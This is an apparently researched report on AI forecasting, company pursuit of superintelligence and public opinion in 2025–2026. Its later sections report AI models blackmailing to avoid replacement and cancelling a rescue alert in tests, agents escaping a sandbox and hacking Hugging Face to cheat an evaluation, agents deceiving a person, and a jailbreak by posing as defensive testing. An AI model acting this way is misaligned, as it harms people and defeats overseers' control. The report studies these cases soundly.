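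The reply addresses tasks that are hard to automate but not experiments that take a long time to run. The scenario partly allows for these, since a shortage of computing power limits the speedup in algorithmic progress to 50 times, even though the copies of Agent-4 do a year's thinking every week. Greenblatt's hundredfold gain is an extrapolation, because nobody has observed a researcher far better than the best human. The scenario's speed depends more on that gain than on anything else.

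The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case against this kind of forecast in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published the same month. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. An invention has little effect until people build useful products with it, and organizations are slow to reorganize around those products, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a model that excels on tests in 2027 would still take many years to change most workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept and recommend making society more resilient instead of planning for a single catastrophic takeover.

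Much of the essay's argument that adoption is slow could be true without ruling out *AI 2027*, because the scenario's decisive events happen inside one company, before most of the economy has adopted the technology. The *AI 2027* team made this point to Anton Leicht, a policy writer who had argued that investors would demand successful products before paying for ever larger data centers. The team replied that explosive progress would last only about a year and that private demonstrations would keep investors interested for that long. The two sides therefore mainly disagree about whether AI research can speed up enormously without the rest of the world's cooperation. If a lack of experiments, money or real-world data prevents that, the slow spread of technology that Narayanan and Kapoor describe applies to AI research too.

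### The race with China

Critics have also accused the scenario of promoting a race with China. The team says that the scenario is not a recommendation and that it prefers slowing down to racing. The plot supports this, since people justify every reckless decision by their fear of China, and the race kills them. The president also turns down a Chinese offer that might have saved everyone.

But AI 2027 also portrays China as a thief only months behind, and a reader who accepts this could conclude that America should go faster. Vance's comments to Douthat suggest this is a real possibility. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might keep going. He may have held this view before reading the scenario, but reading it evidently did not change his mind.

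Other readers thought the story underestimated China. The host of AI Explained thought the team gave China too low a chance of matching or overtaking the United States, and the researcher Max Harms doubted that China would clearly be falling behind.

### What happened in 2026

AI progress has been somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to the AI Futures Project's own grading. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's. In August 2026 the project raised this to between 70 and 90 percent, so ten months of progress in the scenario took 11 to 14 months in reality. The project chose the measures and did the scoring, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but many of the predictions were specific enough for others to check.

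The section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was fairly accurate. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. The scenario projected revenue of $35 billion for OpenBrain in 2026, and one of the graders, commenting on the blog Second Thoughts, wrote that real revenue was ahead of the predictions.

How much AI speeds up programmers is less certain. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated a fourfold speedup on average, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. METR measured a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speedup. The scenario depends on AI speeding up research, which is not the same as speeding up programming.

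The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. The team saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged its companies' AI projects or made computing power a top priority. The best Chinese models were around seven months behind the American ones, close to the six months in the story. In the scenario, the leading American company was also secure against criminal hackers and disloyal employees by then, but the team judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents.

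The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They changed mainly because time horizons had been doubling about every four months, faster than either had assumed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes progress on time horizons as already faster than exponential, but it mainly covers software tasks on which AI can check its own work. It reports that poor judgment still limits AI on many other tasks.

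In August the team tried a method that does not rely on time horizons. Kokotajlo assumed that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that programming is fully automated at a speed-up of 20. Going from 2 to 20 takes a little over four doublings of that part, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028. The team's three current methods give similar dates. They are not fully independent, because the same few people choose their inputs, but they add support to a forecast that had depended heavily on one disputed assumption about growth. The story's timeline is early but not absurd, since these dates are about a year later.

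### The public in the scenario

Ordinary Americans have surprisingly little influence on events in *AI 2027*. They dislike AI throughout, and late in 2026 some 10,000 of them protest in Washington. In July 2027, 60 percent disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 percent approve. The White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance, but the AI race continues.

The team expected this dislike to have little effect on the public's priorities. It predicted that in 2027 only 4 percent of Americans would name AI to Gallup as the country's most important problem, even with AI able to hack as well as top experts. In the story, the share reaches 20 percent only after the leak about Agent-4. When the host of AI Explained objected that people would be angrier than that, the AI Futures Project replied that companies would keep AI's most frightening abilities secret, and that it is hard for an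 issue to gain share on Gallup's question, where climate change had received just 1 percent the month before.

Even this modest forecast overestimated the rise in public salience. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called salience "our biggest predictive error" because the survey it had chosen showed no progress. The team suspected that it had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more salient to its members than it had a year earlier. They may be right, but people who work on AI are badly placed to judge how often other people think about it.

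## AI companies' open pursuit of superintelligence

Between January and November 2025, the leaders of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft's AI division each announced that they were working toward superintelligence. *AI 2027* predicted that AI companies would hide their most frightening abilities from the public, but these companies were open about their ambitions.

The word "superintelligence" was once used mainly by philosophers, futurists and a small number of AI researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it the title of a 2014 book about the dangers of machines that outthink people. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligent machines, and warned that they could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". AIwire's *OpenAI Sets Ambitious Course Toward Superintelligence* (2025) quotes that warning and notes that OpenAI had since disbanded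 teams that worked on safety. By 2025, OpenAI was presenting superintelligence more as its next goal than as a hazard to prepare for.

### The announcements

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Reflections*, a blog post looking back on the company's history. He wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He promised much faster scientific discovery, which would bring greater prosperity, and conceded that this sounded like science fiction. His only reference to danger was the need "to act with great care", and he didn't name anything that could go wrong. General-interest outlets such as TIME reported on the post, so the news reached people who don't read Altman's blog.

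About two weeks later, at the White House, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. They called the project critical on the path to AGI and promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs, but did not mention any risks.

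In February Altman (2025) explained why he thought such sums made sense. In a post called "Three Observations", he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly follows the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it:

intelligence ≈ log(resources)

If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal step in intelligence requires ten times the resources. Raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion might buy one step, but the next would take $100 billion and the one after that $1 trillion. This is a poor investment unless each step is worth at least ten times as much as the one before. Altman claimed that it eventually would be, because the value of each equal step grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop". He could point to measurements over many orders of magnitude for the link between resources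 and intelligence, but he gave no figures for the value of intelligence, on which the case for spending depends.

On June 10, Altman went much further in "The Gentle Singularity", writing that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He described OpenAI as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, robots to do real-world tasks in 2027, and intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s.

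He was also more candid about the downsides than he had been in January. He expected "whole classes of jobs going away" and warned that a small flaw in an AI's goals could do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people use it. He was announcing the takeoff while alignment, the problem of reliably making AI act on what people want in the long term, was still unsolved, and solving it was the first step in his plan. He also wrote that AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". *AI 2027* had described the fully developed form of this process two months earlier.

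In September Altman said he wanted to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. OpenAI had described Stargate as a $500 billion project for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a gigawatt a week would cost $2.6 trillion a year, around a twelfth of the American economy. Altman said reaching this rate would take years, and mass production might lower the price.

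In June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gathered the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, after agreeing to pay more than $14 billion for a large minority stake in Wang's company, Scale AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was trying to keep his employees from leaving for Meta, said on a podcast that month that Meta had offered some of them signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that Altman was exaggerating how common such offers were.

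Zuckerberg explained the purpose on July 30 in a public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said everyone would get a personal superintelligence, probably through glasses, that would help them reach their goals and be a better friend. He acknowledged "novel safety concerns" but did not describe them. In his most alarming lines, he accused others in the industry of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". He also said the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence empowered people or replaced "large swaths of society". According to the Indian outlet Madhyamam, Meta expected total expenses, including those unrelated to AI, of $114 billion to $118 billion for 2025.

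Microsoft was the last to join the pursuit. Its deal with OpenAI had limited what its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, could do, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. On November 6, he announced his own superintelligence team. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promised AI that would stay under human control and serve people, with cheap companions for everyone, expert medical diagnosis and help with clean energy. He gave no budget for the plan.

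Suleyman admitted more about the risks than Altman or Zuckerberg did. He asked how anyone could guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and wrote that he had met nobody with "a reassuring answer". Every laboratory and government would have to keep such systems contained forever. He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

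His solution was to build narrower systems. His main example was a diagnostic tool that solved 85 percent of a medical journal's hardest cases, while doctors solved about 20 percent. An AI that is superhuman only at diagnosis is not superintelligence in the usual sense, so Microsoft had adopted the word for a more modest and probably more popular goal.

### Why the announcements might have worried people

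Most of what the companies published was optimistic, but it contributed to public concern because it also acknowledged risks, and people tend to believe a seller's admissions more readily than its promises. When the head of Microsoft's AI division writes that nobody knows how to guarantee safety, the claim is harder to dismiss than it would be from a campaigner. The same is true of Altman's statements about jobs disappearing and of the job losses that Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecast in May 2025.

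The companies also pursued superintelligence without asking the public, and none of Altman, Zuckerberg or Suleyman made the work conditional on what the public decided. Altman wrote that the sooner the world began a conversation about the limits on AI the better, but in the same post he announced that the takeoff was under way. Judging by the poll that accompanied October's Statement on Superintelligence, most Americans would have preferred to wait.

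The scale of investment probably added to public concern too. Blog posts about superintelligence are easy to write, and before 2025 a sensible person could ignore most of them. Half a trillion dollars of investment is harder to ignore, especially when some of it pays for a data center nearby.

All of this is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. No study appears to isolate the effect of company statements on public opinion, and no national pollster seems to have asked Americans whether they had heard about these statements. Gallup's survey with Bentley University found that trust in businesses' use of AI had improved slightly by May 2025, though one would expect it to fall if the January announcements had alarmed people. However, the question covered all businesses that use AI, and someone could trust a bank's chatbot while distrusting OpenAI's plans.

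The timing makes OpenAI a more plausible influence on public opinion than the other two companies. "Reflections" and Stargate both fall between YouGov's polls of December 2024 and March 2025, so unlike *AI 2027*, they came early enough to have contributed to the first rise in negative expectations. But the same three months also included Donald Trump's return to office, with technology executives prominent at his inauguration, and DeepSeek's release of a powerful Chinese model, which caused American technology shares to fall sharply. Concern about human extinction barely changed in that time. If the announcements contributed, they seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI in general rather than more afraid of a takeover, which would make sense, since neither announcement mentioned one.

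"The Gentle Singularity" appeared shortly before YouGov's late June poll, too late to account for much of the second rise. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) put the essay's readership at nearly 600,000, fewer people than visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. Zuckerberg's letter and Microsoft's new team came after the rise was over. Stargate is the announcement most likely to have affected ordinary Americans, because it involved the White House and an enormous sum, and people could hear about it without reading an essay.

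### The case that it was marketing

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think the public should be skeptical of talk of superintelligence. Their book *The AI Con*, published in May 2025, argues that "AI" is a marketing term for a jumble of different technologies, and that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding any of it. In their view, people who promise paradise and people who warn of extinction both wrongly assume that all-powerful machines are coming. They argue that this assumption makes the products look more impressive and draws attention away from present harms such as surveillance and worse working conditions.

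Much of the record fits this reading. Altman was raising money on a scale that only an extraordinary goal could justify, and his formula implied that investors should never stop investing. Ars Technica described many of his statements as "hustles" or "pitches". Zuckerberg's ambition led to smart glasses, a product Meta already sold, and Goldman (2025) asked in the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’* why the pitch felt "so underwhelming". The promised dates also shifted. In June 2025 Altman called superintelligence close, but in OpenAI's tenth-anniversary post that December he was "almost certain" that the company would build it within another ten years, a much safer prediction.

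In 2025, AI companies mostly appealed to hope when promoting their work. None of the posts in which Altman, Zuckerberg and Suleyman set out their aims used the word "extinction", and only Suleyman dwelt on losing control. OpenAI had mentioned extinction in 2023, when it had far less to sell. A popular version of the critique, that companies advertise the danger to make their products seem powerful, therefore fits 2025 less well.

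The hundreds of billions of dollars committed to AI show that the companies and their investors expected it to be very valuable, but not necessarily that they expected superintelligence. People who reply to the critics usually cite this spending as evidence that superintelligence was more than a slogan. OpenAI said later in 2025 that it expected to exceed the $500 billion it had promised for Stargate. But the same data centers run ordinary chatbots, and Altman called more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue".

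Later events are better evidence against the view that the technology was mostly hype. Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by mid-2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They saw "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Employees who own shares in these companies have little to gain from asking for a slowdown. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had made chief scientist of its superintelligence lab, commented that he thought the leading companies were very close to AI that could outdo the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

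AI companies' warnings can be both sincere and promotional. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay, on humanity gaining "almost unimaginable power", as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement" for Anthropic. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, though few other industries would include one like it.

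### Calls to slow down in 2026

In spring 2026, TechRadar noted that OpenAI's language about AGI had softened considerably since "The Gentle Singularity". But by July, Altman was looking past superintelligence again. He told an interviewer that for the first time in over a decade he had thought about "what is the next thing" (Fortune, 2026).

The leaders of AI companies then began calling for slower progress. In September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. The Times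 of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, quickly agreed.

Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He was not asking for a halt, and he thought the pause that the 2023 open letter demanded would have achieved little. The models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, he argued, comparing such research to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

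In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was likely to lead to the worst outcomes but objected to letting the competing companies set the rules. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning and about to sell shares to the public. Amodei had written that a coordinated slowdown would spare companies from "sacrificing commercial advantage", and the leading company has the most advantage to preserve. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to write the rules.

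The government initially left the rules to the companies. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that promised outside evaluators and independent oversight but relied on the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He later explained, "It's not artificial, it's super" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The order will make future polls harder to interpret, because respondents who hear "superintelligence" may now think of the chatbot on a government website.

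In November, Amodei proposed a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

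Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, also warned that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" if AI improved itself without any constraints, and he urged leaders not to hand society over to it. Sixteen months earlier, Zuckerberg had opened his letter by saying that Meta's AI was starting to improve itself, and had offered this as a reason for optimism.

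## Reports of AI models misbehaving

Most warnings about losing control of AI concerned future systems, but on May 22, 2025, Anthropic reported troubling behavior in Claude Opus 4, a model it released that day. The findings appeared in the model's 120-page system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model. Journalists concentrated on a test in which the model threatened to expose an affair.

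### The blackmail tests

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by telling it to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Emails in the test implied that another AI would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the new AI was more capable and had the same values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The researchers therefore designed this test to leave it only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement.

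In June, Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic misalignment*, covering 16 models from several developers. Each model monitored a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, the researchers told the model to serve American interests, while the company was moving towards a global outlook and planned to replace the model that day. In a second version, the researchers gave the model no goal, and its replacement shared its priorities. For each of seven models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which the model attempted blackmail.

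| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. Giving Claude Opus 4 a rule against using people's personal affairs as leverage, along with two similar rules, cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. In a more extreme scenario, an executive was running out of oxygen in a server room, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Seven of the ten models in the published results canceled the alert in more than half of their runs.

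Anthropic cautioned that it knew of no such behavior in real use and that it had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make its own models more likely to misbehave. It added that putting the important clues close together may have prompted the models to use them. The system card had concluded that Claude Opus 4's faults did not add up to "a major new risk".

Few of these caveats reached the headlines. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* explained only further down that the company was fictional and the model's choices were limited. Fortune's headline said the model threatened to reveal an "engineer's affair to avoid being shut down", which made the engineer sound real, although the article, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025), called the test fictional just below. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows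 ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) presented blackmail as something the model could do and didn't mention a test. In June, Fortune (2025) did tell readers that Anthropic had limited the models' choices. The reporting was mostly accurate, but someone who saw only the headlines could easily have concluded that an AI had blackmailed a real person.

### Whether the tests forced the outcome

In *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, the journalist Edwards (2025) called the scenarios "highly contrived" and the results "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience that a chatbot in this test had copied itself to another server because it did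 not want to be shut down. According to the magazine, the transcripts show that a human had told the chatbot to care about its goal.

Anthropic's second version, which gave the models no goal, partly addresses this objection. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing altogether, but Claude Opus 4 still did so in 86 percent of runs, so the instruction explains little of its behavior.

One complaint was that the researchers had closed off every harmless option. Anthropic agreed that it had done this and said that it made the results easier to compare. It argued that companies should look for such tendencies while models still have little power, so that there is time to correct them. The legal scholar Salib (2025) went further in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, treating the study as evidence that "rogue AI" was no longer just science fiction.

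Anthropic also tested whether the models blackmailed only because they recognized the scenario as fictional. It asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. Out of 500 runs, the model classified the situation as real in about 107 and blackmailed in 55 percent of those. It classified the situation as a test in about 324 and blackmailed in 6.5 percent of those. Anthropic suggested that more realistic scenarios might produce more blackmail. The results are weak evidence for this, because the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to classify a scenario as real may also have made it more likely to blackmail. Anthropic also warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behavior.

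Models may misbehave partly because they imitate examples in their training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in one of Anthropic's earlier experiments, because its training data included about 150,000 published transcripts from that research. Anthropic says it largely fixed this and thinks the transcripts are very unlikely to have influenced the model more broadly. But a model that is only imitating a blackmailer could still do real damage if it had access to real email.

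Of the episodes in 2025, the blackmail tests were the most relevant to catastrophic risk because they concerned an AI resisting human control. The timing is also consistent with the tests having raised public concern. Both reports appeared between April and late June, when YouGov recorded a second rise in negative expectations and concern about extinction was probably rising too. However, *AI 2027* and the warnings about jobs reached the public in the same months, and no pollster seems to have asked whether people had heard about the tests. When Civiqs asked Americans that spring and summer why they thought AI was unsafe, their main reasons were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors, and a lack of control and regulation. Concern about control might include fear of a scheming model, but most people seem to have had more ordinary failings in mind.

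### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, publicly praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had wanted Grok to be less "politically correct", and had announced on July 4 that it had improved significantly (Ha, 2025, *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’*).

xAI apologized that weekend. Its explanation, in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, was that a recent update had introduced "deprecated code" that made Grok susceptible to other users' posts, including extremist ones. The company said that the code was active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying language model. Musk gave a slightly different account, that Grok had been too eager to please its users, a fault that does more serious harm when a chatbot's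 user is vulnerable. Neither explanation accounts for xAI's failure to catch the problem before the public did.

Some early headlines made the episode sound milder than it was. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) used the company's own word for the posts and mentioned antisemitism only in the article. AP News' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025) included the antisemitism but put the removal of the posts first. Neither headline mentioned that Musk wanted a less restrained chatbot, which is probably the most useful background.

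The episode had little to do with catastrophic risk. xAI could switch the faulty code off, and the harm was offensive speech. At most, it was a public reminder that a leading company could change its model without knowing how the model would behave. YouGov's polls show no sign that it changed public opinion, since negative expectations barely moved between late June and August.

### The hacking campaign

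In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers had used Claude to attack other organizations, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the hackers went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work on its own. The hackers got past Claude's safety training by convincing it that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm.

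The Wall Street Journal covered the story early, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Headlines generally stressed the novelty and the automation, as in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025). People chose the targets and deceived the model into helping, although "orchestrated" suggests that the AI was in charge. The headlines also left out that only a handful of the intrusions worked and that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out to be useless. Most of the public evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its model was powerful and its security team was alert.

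This was a case of misuse, not of an AI escaping control. It bears on catastrophic risk only indirectly, because the same methods could one day help someone attack a power grid or a hospital system. Nearly nine in ten American adults already thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to a Gallup poll that Semafor covered before the report came out. YouGov polls from before and after the report, in August 2025 and January 2026, show no clear rise in negative expectations.

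### Real incidents in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei cited the attack when he called for slower progress that September. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it as the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves, and complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications.

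OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and was testing their hacking skills on 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages and to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. One agent wrote that this was "arguably unauthorized" before deciding to continue. In many cases the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not raise their scores.

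OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and attributes it mainly to cheating. During training, the model most responsible had increasingly looked for hidden files and weaknesses in its test environment, which the training rewarded. METR and Redwood Research published an independent 91-page review, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

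The disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude had entered the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model identified its target as real and continued. Another considered the possibility but rejected it, partly because it took the year 2026 on the system's clock as proof of a simulation. A third stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing "a goal of its own" and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

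ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) did not match this account, since Claude had gone through an open connection without trying to escape. "Escaped" was accurate for OpenAI's models. Kahn and Forlini (2026) included the models' motive, wanting to cheat on an evaluation, in the headline of *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the safeguards.

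These incidents weaken the argument that the blackmail tests were too artificial to matter. OpenAI's researchers did not set out to make hacking another company the only way to succeed, but they gave a task that may have been impossible to a model that rarely gives up. The result was similar to the dilemma Anthropic had constructed in 2025. The Anthropic incidents also show that a model can mistake the real world for a test, which makes it less reassuring that Claude Opus 4 had behaved better when it thought it was being tested.

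The critics were right about motive, though, since neither company reported that its models had acted to avoid being shut down. OpenAI said that training had rewarded cheating, which is a design flaw of the kind Edwards described, but this flaw led to a break-in at another company. The incidents are much better evidence for the general warning that models may break rules to complete a task than for the idea that an AI would fight to avoid shutdown. They also happened during evaluations without the usual protections, and Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

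Britain's AI Security Institute provided more evidence in August. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorized actions during the institute's tests, and that one had tried to trick a person into running malicious code. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) treated the findings as part of a growing problem of control.

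All of this came too late to explain the change in opinion during 2025, but it may have affected opinion since. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, too long a period to attribute the increase to one summer's news. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that focus groups in July and August 2026 found an argument for safety rules that was compelling to both conservatives and liberals. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and only then raised future catastrophes. The groups were small and the firm was testing messages, so the result is weak evidence of how many people had heard of the attack.

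Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill cites the incident as an example of AI evading human control and would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems.

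## Fears of job loss among young graduates

In an interview published on May 28, 2025, the week after Anthropic published its blackmail tests, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The American unemployment rate was then about 4.2 percent. In a labor force of roughly 170 million, the increase he described would put 10 to 27 million more people out of work.

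People mostly used AI to help with their jobs, according to Anthropic's own research, but Amodei thought that within a couple of years they would use it to do the jobs outright. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described the fear that employers would stop creating positions, then stop filling vacancies, then replace their existing workers. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular conservative podcast, told Axios that these job losses would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential election. Amodei's forecast also promoted his own products, but he suggested taxing AI companies about 3 percent of their model revenue, which he admitted was against his interests.

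The article offered little evidence that the losses had begun. It listed job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike, but quoted only CrowdStrike, which cut 500 jobs, as mentioning AI. The headline's phrase "white-collar bloodbath" does not appear in the article's quotes from Amodei.

Other outlets soon applied the forecast to that summer's graduates. Good Morning America's *AI risks 'broken' career ladder for college graduates, some experts say* (2025) reported that AI could halve "entry-level jobs" within five years. Omitting "white-collar" made the claim much broader, since many people start work in shops, restaurants and warehouses.

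### Unemployment among recent graduates

Graduates were already having trouble finding work when Amodei spoke. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that nearly 6 percent of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.2 percent of all workers, according to NewsNation's *Recent college graduates increasingly unemployed, research finds*. This reversed the pattern of the 1990s and early 2000s, when recent graduates typically had lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). AI seemed an obvious cause because it was good at the writing, programming and analysis that companies often give new graduates.

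In *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, Waldron traces most of the news stories about struggling graduates to the New York Fed's April 2025 report and a later one by the consulting firm Oxford Economics. The Oxford researchers mainly blamed a change in hiring by technology companies while the supply of workers was growing, and treated AI as only part of the explanation.

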